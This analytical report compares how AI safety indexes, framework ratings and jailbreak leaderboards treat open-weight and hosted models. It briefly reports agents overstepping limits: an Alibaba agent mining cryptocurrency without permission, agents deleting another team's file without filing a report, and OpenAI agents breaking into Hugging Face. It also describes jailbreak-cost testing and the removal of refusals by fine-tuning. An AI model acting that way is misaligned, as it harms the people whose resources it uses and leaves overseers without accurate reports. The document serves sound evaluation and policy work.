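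Z.AI, which had released the full weights of GLM-5, reported that it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. That can be true of its API and chatbot, but not of the copies of GLM-5 on other people's machines. The question does not require companies to specify which releases their answers cover, so Z.AI had no reason to draw the distinction.

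The answer earned Z.AI some credit. The Future of Life Institute lists "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among the company's strengths. Part of that praise is for measures that also help with downloaded models, such as the emergency plan, and part is for a rollback that is limited to Z.AI's own service. The credit's effect on Z.AI's grade can't be isolated. Experts who relied only on the grading sheet may have given the credit to Alibaba, although the institute also sent them the survey results.

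OpenAI gave a more careful answer to another survey question, which asked whether companies had trained their flagship model to excel at dangerous tasks as a safety test before release. It replied that it had not done so for GPT-5.5, whose weights it does not release, but had done so for gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. From an answer like this, the experts can tell which model has which protection.

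### Incidents and military use that a publisher cannot see

The record of incidents can also make publishers of downloadable models look safer than they are. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and uncovered what it described as a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about thirty targets. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations as appropriate and published a report, so the campaign now appears in its record. If the group had used a downloaded copy of Mistral Large 3, Mistral would have had no logs to search, and the campaign might not have appeared in Mistral's record.

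The entries for the open-weight developers fit this pattern, since they all concern systems or products that the companies ran themselves. Mistral's entry describes hackers who stole source code and training data, DeepSeek's describes an unsecured database and attacks on its website, and Z.AI's describes an app that collected too much user data. The institute listed no harm from a downloaded copy of any of the three flagship models, but that isn't evidence that no such harm occurred.

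The other new indicator, military use, can create the opposite problem for a publisher. The institute's list of DeepSeek's "major engagements" includes a military vehicle from the state-owned arms company Norinco that runs on DeepSeek, and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek's models in its hospitals. Since anyone can download the weights, neither example shows that DeepSeek took part or even knew. The institute also cites a US official's claim that DeepSeek gave China's military and intelligence services access to more than its open models. If true, that would be DeepSeek's own action and fair to grade.

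Mistral cannot make the same defence. It has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, so it chose those customers, whether or not it releases its weights. But according to the institute, the experts explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.

### How far one indicator could move the total

The fine-tuning indicator is the one on which Mistral's decision to publish most clearly cost it marks. Suppose that all indicators in a domain count equally. This indicator is one of nine in one of six domains, so it makes up 1/54 of the total. If Mistral went from an F to an A+ on it, the total would rise by

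4.3 × 1/9 × 1/6 = 4.3/54 ≈ 0.08 points.

Mistral would score 0.41 and still come last with an F. The table below compares this with other changes, again with equal weighting and assuming that Mistral currently scores zero on each affected indicator.

| Change | Gain | Mistral's new total |
|---|---|---|
| A+ for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| The same, plus full credit for private hosting | 0.12 | 0.45 |
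| A+ for fine-tuning, watermarking, privacy, incidents and system prompts | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| A safety framework that earns a C-, like Meta's | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.50 to 0.61 |

The third row shows that Mistral could just pass if it had perfect marks on all five indicators. But this is far more than fairness to publishers would require. Mistral could publish the system prompt of its chatbot or watermark its output today, and several hosts also did badly on these points. (The last row gives a range because Mistral's F for safety frameworks could stand for any average below 0.7.)

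The 0.08 figure is a rough guide because the experts never graded the indicators separately. One expert may have ignored fine-tuning, while another may have considered it the most important fact in the domain. If all the experts had graded current harms on this indicator alone, changing it from an F to an A+ would have added 0.72 points (4.3/6) to Mistral's score, raising it to 1.05, a D. For that change to raise Mistral's score to the 0.7 needed to pass, the experts would have had to give the indicator just over half the weight in its domain (0.37 × 6/4.3 ≈ 0.52).

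There is little sign that they did. The institute's summary of the experts' comments on current harms covers benchmark results, lawsuits, sexualised images and military work, but does not mention open weights or fine-tuning.

Letter grades also make the effect uneven, because a small improvement might leave an expert's grade unchanged or raise it from an F to a D-. If every expert who graded current harms had raised Mistral's grade by that one step, its total would have risen by up to 0.12.

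An expert's view of openness could also influence grades in other domains. Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. An expert who thinks publishing a powerful model is reckless might also lower the developer's grade for existential safety, and calculations based on single indicators wouldn't reveal this. But it probably made little difference to Mistral's F in that domain, since Meta, Alibaba and xAI, whose flagships are hosted, got the same grade.

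A difference of 0.08 points could matter more for a company near a boundary. xAI was 0.05 points short of a D-, and Z.AI finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, so a misplaced survey answer or an outdated table row might change a grade or a rank.

### Open weights compared with other explanations

xAI and Z.AI show that neither way of releasing a flagship determines whether a company fails. xAI hosts its flagship, has a published safety framework and still got an F. Z.AI published its flagship's weights and scored 0.23 points more.

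xAI's failing grade for current harms came from a service under its own control. The experts criticised the mass generation of sexualised images, including images of children, by its chatbot Grok. The company announced restrictions on the Grok account on its social network X, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Hosting gave xAI the means to stop this, and it did not use them well enough.

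Z.AI got a C- for current harms, the domain that contains the fine-tuning indicator. Alibaba, whose flagship is hosted, got the same grade, and Meta got a D-. Mistral got an F, although its flagship's fine-tuning entry is practically the same as Z.AI's. Z.AI's total is 0.55 points higher than Mistral's, and the difference in current harms accounts for between 30% and 60% of that gap. Releasing weights can hardly explain the difference, since both companies released theirs.

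Benchmarks are a more likely reason. Four of the nine indicators in this domain are collections of safety tests. Of the eight companies with results (Meta had none), Mistral did worst on all four. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, Mistral scored 0.40. The next lowest score was 0.77, and the highest was Z.AI's 0.94. Developers train a model to refuse before they release it, so a company that publishes its models for download can do well on such a test.

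On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford, Mistral averaged 0.67 and Google's Gemini 0.87, but the two averages appear to be calculated differently. Mistral's average includes a score of 0.14 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its published average matches the mean of its other four tests. With the zero included, Gemini would have averaged 0.70, close to Mistral. BBQ counts only answers that match exactly, so Gemini's zero may well come from a failed test run, but then Mistral's 0.14 might also be partly due to the format of its answers. This discrepancy is unrelated to open weights, and correcting it would not change Mistral's results on the other three sets of tests. Mistral was last by a clear margin on at least one of those, AIR-Bench.

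Missing documents also lowered Mistral's scores in other domains. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba had published no safety framework by the time the institute stopped collecting evidence. Under the framework criteria it borrows from SaferAI, the institute gave the four companies credit only for signing general commitments and, in the case of Z.AI and Alibaba, for having safety teams. Z.AI has since written a framework with Concordia AI. It describes the release of a later model, GLM-5.3, and shows that a company can write one for open-weight models.

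Among the companies with hosted models, Alibaba is the best match for Mistral and DeepSeek, because it also lacked a framework and did not answer the survey. It scored 0.87, which is 0.40 more than DeepSeek and 0.54 more than Mistral. Openness could explain part of these gaps, but with equal weighting the fine-tuning indicator accounts for at most 0.08 of either. Alibaba also had excellent benchmark results, including 0.98 on HELM Safety, and the experts thought it had dealt properly with an incident in which one of its AI agents began mining cryptocurrency without permission. Z.AI's misplaced survey answer may also have helped Alibaba.

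The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the ten indicators on information sharing, and it lets a company report unpublished practices, as Google DeepMind did with its whistleblowing policy. However, companies with more safety staff probably have both more to report and more time to fill in forms, so the pattern does not prove that silence lowers a grade. Z.AI's lead over Alibaba, the highest-scoring company that did not answer, was also tiny. Still, Mistral passed up a chance to tell the experts about its plans for emergencies and the private use of its models.

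Mistral could also gain marks on whistleblowing without changing how it releases models. Three of the four indicators in the governance domain concern whistleblowing, and the institute found no whistleblower policy at Mistral. Because the domain has so few indicators, each is worth up to 0.18 points with equal weighting, more than twice as much as protection from fine-tuning.

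## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only companies' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will look for severe risks in its models, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. A company gets no credit for a safeguard it uses but leaves out of its framework, and it loses no marks for breaking a promise. Mistral had no safety framework for the Future of Life Institute to grade.

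Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had done so. They used 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification, or which dangers the company looks for
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it accepts and how it would notice too much
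- risk treatment, or which safeguards it will use
- risk governance, or who decides and who checks the decisions

SaferAI marks each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gives less credit for "we may" than for "we will". It took its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so it expected low scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%. Cohere came last with 8%, perhaps partly because its framework has a different purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere emphasises risks in particular domains instead of focusing solely on catastrophes. A company that matched the highest mark on every criterion would have scored 51%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework.

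These scores, from the March 2026 version of the study, don't cover the frameworks that Anthropic published in February 2026 and Meta published in April. The Future of Life Institute, which uses SaferAI's criteria in its own index, wrote in July 2026 that the companies' updated frameworks still "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority for decisions.

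The 12 companies SaferAI rated include few publishers of open weights. Mistral and Z.AI had not kept the Seoul promise, which Alibaba and DeepSeek never made. Of the five companies in the 2025 transparency index whose flagship models had open weights, SaferAI rated only Meta.

### Promises and practice

Companies differ greatly in how much they publish. SaferAI scores the promises in one document from each, so its comparisons don't reward companies for publishing more. But a good framework doesn't guarantee good conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also found that companies outside the leading five had the highest mark on 24 of the 65 criteria, possibly because, they suggest, these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

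SaferAI's focus on promises also helps explain why it put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put Meta far behind. Meta was more explicit about how it would model risks and monitor its models after release, whereas Google DeepMind often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

### From a risk threshold to a required control

SaferAI wants a company to commit in advance to a chain of if-then rules. The company first decides how much harm it will tolerate. It then picks a measurable warning sign that a model might exceed this limit, and sets a risk threshold, which is the level of that sign at which the company must act. For each risk threshold it sets a control threshold, which is how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches the risk threshold. Finally, it names the safeguards and gives evidence that they meet the control threshold.

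Meta's 2025 framework contains most of the links in such a chain. Among the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent was a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. Its example of a warning sign was a model that reliably solves hacking challenges as well as a professional. If tests showed that the model would give attackers significant help, Meta would restrict access to a core research team and protect the weights from theft. This last link was weak because Meta did not explain how it would restrict access or protect the weights.

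SaferAI divides the controls for misuse and theft into containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures keep the weights from being stolen or leaked, for example through encryption and limits on staff access. Deployment measures prevent misuse of a model that people can already use. The company Magic wrote in its framework that its deployment measures generally work only while its models are "securely in our possession". Someone who steals the weights can use the model as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

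### Applying the deployment test

SaferAI's ratings are fair to publishers if a publisher can earn the same mark as an equally careful host, and on containment it mostly can. For each risk threshold, SaferAI asks developers to set a containment threshold that "must be satisfied" once a model reaches the risk threshold. Publishers and hosts can both promise to give only a few vetted staff access to a model with dangerous abilities. The publisher must also promise not to publish such a model, because it cannot guard weights it has given away.

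SaferAI's ratings fit less well for models that the publisher considers safe enough to release. Meta wrote that security for these would "depend on the release strategy", and SaferAI asked for more detail. Meta could have promised to protect the weights until release, but it is unclear whether SaferAI would have accepted this as a complete answer.

A publisher can also earn marks for naming its containment measures. Amazon scored highest on this criterion, with 74%, after describing its security in nearly three pages, including the encryption standard. Any developer can use such measures to protect an unreleased model.

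The deployment criteria are worded neutrally, but SaferAI's examples are mostly measures used by hosted services, such as filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and checking customers' identities. OpenAI scored highest on deployment thresholds expressed in words, with 75%, because it set three targets. Its model should resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals), the company should detect harmful use, and only vetted users should have access to sensitive abilities. A publisher of a downloadable model could match the first target but not the other two.

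A publisher can also withhold a model that crosses the threshold. Meta promised in 2025 to do this for models that would give attackers significant help. SaferAI gave Meta only 10% for the same criterion, because Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. SaferAI's explanation does not mention the promise to withhold models, although withholding may be the most reliable deployment control a publisher has. If SaferAI had given Meta the same 75% as OpenAI, Meta's total would have risen by about 0.6 points.

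The criteria can also be too generous to publishers of downloadable models. SaferAI's example of good evidence for a deployment measure is a set of experiments showing that a certain amount of training makes a model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks. A publisher could get a high mark for such evidence even though users can fine-tune the refusals away without needing a jailbreak.

One item clearly assumes hosting. In its criterion on pausing development, SaferAI asks companies to describe "processes for de-deployment", which means withdrawing a model already in use. The publisher of a downloadable model cannot do this. Stelling and colleagues noted that Meta had left out de-deployment, "likely reflecting their open-source release approach". They still gave Meta 50%, the highest mark any company received on this criterion, and gave the same mark to OpenAI, which had also left out de-deployment.

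An appendix table in the study, which may be out of date, gives different marks for this criterion, 75% for Meta and 25% for OpenAI. The criterion makes up 3.25% of the total (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20), so the difference changes either company's total by 0.8 points. Meta's mark may have been lower because it omitted de-deployment, but OpenAI's mark was higher in the detailed results despite the same omission.

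### How much of the total depends on containment

SaferAI weights its criteria at several nested levels. Containment thresholds are 35% of the control thresholds, which are 30% of a subgroup that makes up 65% of risk analysis and evaluation. Risk analysis and evaluation is a quarter of the total score, so containment thresholds are about 1.7% of the total. Containment measures are 35% of the safeguards, which are half of risk treatment. Risk treatment is also a quarter of the total, so containment measures are about 4.4% of the total. Deployment thresholds and deployment measures have the same weights as their containment counterparts.

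| Group | Calculation | Share of total | Meta's mark | Points for Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment thresholds | 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 | 1.7% | 38% | 0.6 |
| Containment measures | 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35 | 4.4% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Deployment thresholds | 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.35 | 1.7% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Deployment measures | 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35 | 4.4% | 25% | 1.1 |

Containment therefore accounts for 6.1% of the total, and deployment for another 6.1%. Meta earned about one point from each. If SaferAI dropped all four groups and rescaled the rest, Meta's total would rise from 21% to 22%, while Anthropic's would stay at 34%. These criteria therefore explain almost none of the gap between the two companies. Meta did about as badly on the other criteria as on these. It scored lowest on governance, with 15% to Anthropic's 49%, and a publisher can appoint a risk officer or hire an auditor as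 easily as a host can.

### What Meta promised and what it released

Meta's 38% for containment thresholds was the third-highest mark of the 12, behind Google DeepMind and G42, even though Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights at the time. The mark is the average of Meta's scores on two criteria, 75% for describing its thresholds in words and 0% for expressing them in numbers.

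The description had three levels. Meta would restrict a "critical" model to a small number of experts and stop developing it if it could not reduce the risk. It would restrict a "high" model to a core research team and not release it. It could release a "moderate" model. Meta earned its mark mainly for the first two levels, which cover models it would not release. It could therefore score well on guarding weights even though it wrote in the same document that it intended to go on publishing them.

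Meta replaced these rules in April 2026. According to the change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the rule for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the rule for critical ones from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may now publish the weights of a model that it first rated as high-risk if it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also lowered the thresholds. A model now meets them if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the main standard used to be whether it would "uniquely enable" one. The Future of Life Institute had complained in December 2025 that Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high.

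If SaferAI rated the new version, Meta would probably score lower on some criteria and higher on others. Meta's promise for high-risk models is now vaguer, offering "heightened access controls" without saying who would have access. But Meta now gives a number for a deployment threshold, which SaferAI had found almost entirely missing in all 12 frameworks. As an example, Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and 40% when testers try to get round its safeguards. Such figures are more informative for a hosted model than for a downloadable one. Meta partly allows for this by promising that, before an open release, it will also consider attackers who train the model further.

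Meta's releases changed even more than its promises. Its most capable model in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, was open. SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026) reported that by December, Bloomberg's sources expected Meta to move to closed models. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta would eventually offer open versions of its new models. It would first check that they added no new safety risks, and would keep some pieces proprietary, according to *Scoop*. Meta then released Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which *Life After Llama* called a significant loss for developers.

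In August, Meta turned back towards open weights. It published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer (eWeek, *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, 2026), and promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. Meta made this promise only five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

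SaferAI's rating stayed at 38% throughout because it was based on Meta's February 2025 framework. Anyone who took the rating as a measure of how well Meta's flagship model was protected would have been wrong about Llama 4 Maverick. The framework's promises could at least apply to Muse Spark, but Meta had rewritten them by then.

### Containment before and after release

The best argument for scoring publishers on containment is that every model starts out closed. While a company is still testing a model, a thief could steal the weights and release them before the company has decided whether to. The stolen version might also lack safeguards the company meant to add. This applied to Muse Spark 1.2 as much as to any model from Anthropic. Containment matters even more if the tests go badly, because a publisher that decides to withhold a dangerous model has to guard it for as long as it keeps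 the weights.

However, the protection ends when the company publishes the weights. A company could have excellent security, earn all 6.1 points and release the weights for download the next day, and readers could not tell from the containment mark that it had done so.

Both points are right, but one applies before a model's release and the other after it. The argument for containment justifies the criteria for rating company frameworks, because the companies' promises cover future models, some of which may be too dangerous to publish, but it does not justify using the mark to describe a model that people can already download. SaferAI could make this clear by asking companies to protect a model's weights until release, much as the EU's Code of Practice ends its rule on securing weights when a developer publishes them.

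The decision to publish would then need its own criterion. SaferAI's closest criterion is whether a company clearly describes how it makes "key development and deployment decisions". Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored 75% on it, so companies that publish weights are at no disadvantage here. But the criterion makes up only 1.6% of the total (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), about a quarter of the share for containment, and a company can do well on it without explaining when it would publish weights instead of hosting a model. Meta goes somewhat further in its new framework, promising to update its published risk report if a move from closed to open release materially changes its assessment.

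## Leaderboards that test safeguards through hosted services

Several leaderboards now rank models by how they respond when outsiders send them dangerous requests. The result depends on where the testers send the requests. A request to a developer's API passes through the developer's filters as well as the model, so the score measures both together. Someone who downloads the same model may run it without any filters.

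The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards barely interfered with its evaluations of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. Such results are hard to compare with those of hosted models. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

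### Refusals by the service and refusals by the model

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a hosted model. A filter blocks 60 of them before they reach the model. The model refuses 30 of the other 40 and answers 10. A second filter stops 5 of those answers. The tester counts 95 refusals, but 65 came from the service's filters and 30 from the model.

A downloaded copy would receive all 100 requests, including the 60 that the first filter blocked. The test doesn't show how the model would respond to those 60, so its refusal rate could be anywhere from 30%, if it refused none of them, to 90%, if it refused them all. If it refused them as often as it refused the others, the rate would be 75%. Finding the true rate requires running the model without the filters.

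We can therefore learn more about a downloadable model from a bad hosted score than from a good one. If a service answers almost every harmful request despite its filters, the model itself refuses very little, and downloaded copies will too. If a service refuses almost all harmful requests, the model may be cautious, or the filters may be blocking most of them.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

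Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own APIs and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It uses this setup to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each model.

The index has five parts. Four come from public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether common tricks get round a model's refusals. Scale AI's original FORTRESS test (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with its own short marking sheet. It pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one to catch models that refuse too much.

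In this first version, Artificial Analysis covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias.

A model that refused every request would do perfectly on harmful requests but would be useless. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals make up two-thirds of an ordinary average. A hosted model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 85% of harmless ones scores

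2/3 × 95 + 1/3 × 85 ≈ 92.

Without its filters, the same model might refuse only 80% of the harmful requests but answer 95% of the harmless ones, because filters also block some innocent questions. Its score would then be 85. The refusal rate would fall by 15 points but the total by only about seven, so the refusal rate alone is a better measure of protection against misuse.

Artificial Analysis avoided one scoring error by running the open-weight models locally. If it had tested them through hosting companies, some models would have got credit for filters that a downloader doesn't have, and the same weights could have scored differently depending on the host.

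Publishers could repeat Mistral's point that businesses add their own safeguards, but criminals would not add any, and a determined criminal would also remove the model's refusals. The Safety Index takes away the filters but leaves the refusals in place, so it is still generous to open-weight models.

Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. For a hosted model, this breakdown gives a first indication of how much protection would remain if the weights leaked or the company published them. The indication is incomplete because requests that the API blocks may never reach the model.

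### The price of breaking a hosted model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures safeguards by how much it costs to defeat them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026 to see how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak. They define this as an attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area. The five areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each.

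The team tried 1,000 attacks that software put together at random from known elements and 500 that an experienced tester designed. Automated graders then judged whether the answers were relevant and gave usable help.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
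| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the price for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, because the team found no universal jailbreak for the last two models and one may not exist. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that the figures assume an attacker with the nonprofit's own tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices.

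Compared with human judgements on 600 answers, the graders missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. These errors are far too small to explain a gap between 385 and zero. The team judged whether answers were specific and usable, but not whether they were accurate, so the number of jailbreaks doesn't directly measure how much help an attacker would get.

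All four models are closed, and the team accessed them through their developers' APIs. Timm and colleagues point out that hosts usually add defences beyond the model's own training. The $14,000 price for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore for getting past OpenAI's whole service. If OpenAI published the weights, we could learn little from that figure about the downloaded copies.

The team's preparations show how useful open-weight models are to people who need harmful text. The team used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the dangerous requests. It chose three open-weight models to rate them because proprietary models often refused to.

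FAR.AI warns that attackers who fail with one model will try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model attackers can reach. But its leaderboard leaves out open-weight models, which attackers can also reach. A capable downloadable model that refuses nothing would undercut Claude Fable 5's safeguards just as Grok 4.5 does.

### The Minimal Standard after download

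Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers attacks built from 67 elements, alone or in combination. To meet the Standard, a model must not reliably give usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks when someone uses any such attack that is known or easily discovered. Timm and colleagues also recommend five defences that can help a developer meet it. The table marks which of these defences require the developer or another host to run the model.

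| Item | Requires hosting? | What remains after download |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand the listed attacks and their combinations | Not as worded | Trained refusals may withstand them until someone changes the weights |
| Monitor the model's reasoning | Yes | The publisher can supply a monitor, but the user can leave it out |
| Monitor signals inside the model | Yes | The same |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | The same |
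| Train the model to put the developer's instructions before the user's | No | The training stays in the weights, but the person running the copy can write both sets of instructions |
| Test the model against combined attacks | No | The publisher can do this before release, but later repairs reach only those who install them |

Whoever runs the model controls the three defences that require hosting. One monitor reads the model's reasoning for signs that it is about to help with something dangerous. Another looks for such signs in the numbers the model computes as it runs. The third defence is a filter that checks the text going in and coming out. Publishers can make these defences easier to install for users who want them. Mistral, for example, has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter for text and images, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.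 On safety, it didn’t*.

Training a model to rank instructions is less useful against the person who runs it than the "No" in the table suggests. It protects a shop whose chatbot runs on a downloaded model, since customers can't easily override the shop's rules. But a criminal who runs the model at home can set the rules, just as the shop does.

The Standard's wording doesn't assume that a model is hosted, because it specifies a result and leaves the method open. A publisher could in principle meet it through training alone, though this may be much harder in practice. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. They didn't test the models without those layers, so the leaderboard doesn't show how much of the protection came from training.

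FAR.AI writes in its launch statement that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." This criticism is fair to a host that could copy its rivals' filters and has not, but less fair to a publisher of downloadable models, because users can turn off three of the five recommended defences.

A downloadable model could also pass too easily. The first version of the Standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a particular model, including those that use its internal workings, which only someone with the weights can fully examine. A downloadable model could therefore meet the Standard and still be vulnerable to attacks that outsiders can't use against a hosted one.

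FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the Standard when they buy AI systems. If an agency planned to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, testing the complete system would make sense, since that is what staff and the public would use. A pass would not apply to other people's copies of the model.

### GLM-5.2 and the tasks it did not refuse

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI rated its cyber abilities as comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

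The model's safeguards were much further behind. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both research and weapons uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

The Next Web does not specify whether SaferAI used Z.AI's service or ran its own copy. If it used the service, any filters there let all the tasks through. If it ran a copy, the result describes the weights alone, and Z.AI's service might have refused some of the tasks. Either way, the result suggests that a downloaded copy would refuse none of them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* states that the security company hosted the model itself. It found strong technical skills, including in writing custom exploits (programs that take advantage of a security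 flaw).

GLM-5.2's zero contrasts with Claude Opus 4.7's result partly because of how Z.AI trained the model, and not only because it released the model openly. Z.AI could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse these tasks before publishing it, and the company's score of 0.94 on AIR-Bench in the Future of Life Institute's index suggests that it knows how to train refusals. People could have removed the refusals later, but only with some skill and effort. It is therefore fair to mark Z.AI down for its decision about training.

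Refusing every such task also hinders security staff, who need to find flaws before criminals do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different users, and a refusal rate on dual-use tasks can't show which effect is larger. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by testing only requests with no legitimate use.

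Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. The delay could have made downloaded copies safer if Z.AI used it to improve the model's own refusals, but better filters on Z.AI's API would not apply to those copies.

### Open-weight models as agents

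Leaderboards have also begun to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst as agents.

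One of these benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

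Missing filters can't explain a downloadable model's bad result on this test, because the user asks for nothing dangerous and a filter for harmful requests would have nothing to block. Developers can train a model not to cheat whether they plan to host it or publish it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs even though it is hosted.

Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people try to break models. Of the 24 models in its November contest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break. It belongs to NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which is known for open weights. Attempts against it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

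A test published in December 2026 compares open-weight models with each other. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the ranking platform Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which worked in a sandbox with no connection to the internet or real accounts.

| Model | Runs in which it carried out the request |
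|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 8.4% |
| Average of all 15 | about 15% |
| M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% |

The worst model complied about twelve times as often as the best, although anyone can download either. Publishers therefore have a lot of control over how their models behave before anyone modifies them. Arena hasn't yet tested closed models this way, so its results can't show whether they do better.

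Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model had taken a step with its tools before it refused. Testers who read only the final answer would count these cases as safe.

### How well hosted safeguards work

Hosted models vary too much in how hard they are to jailbreak to serve as a standard for downloadable ones. To match Grok 4.5, a publisher would have to make its downloadable model cost $58 to jailbreak, but matching Claude Fable 5 would mean raising that cost to more than $14,000.

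A second ranking supports FAR.AI's order at the top and bottom. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered the security company's leaderboard at the top in August and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. But a later version of the list, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has Grok 4.7 in third place. xAI may have improved the model, its filters or both. Either way, anyone using "Grok" as the standard would need to specify the version.

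Progress can also be uneven within a single company's service. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert attacks that worked across biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

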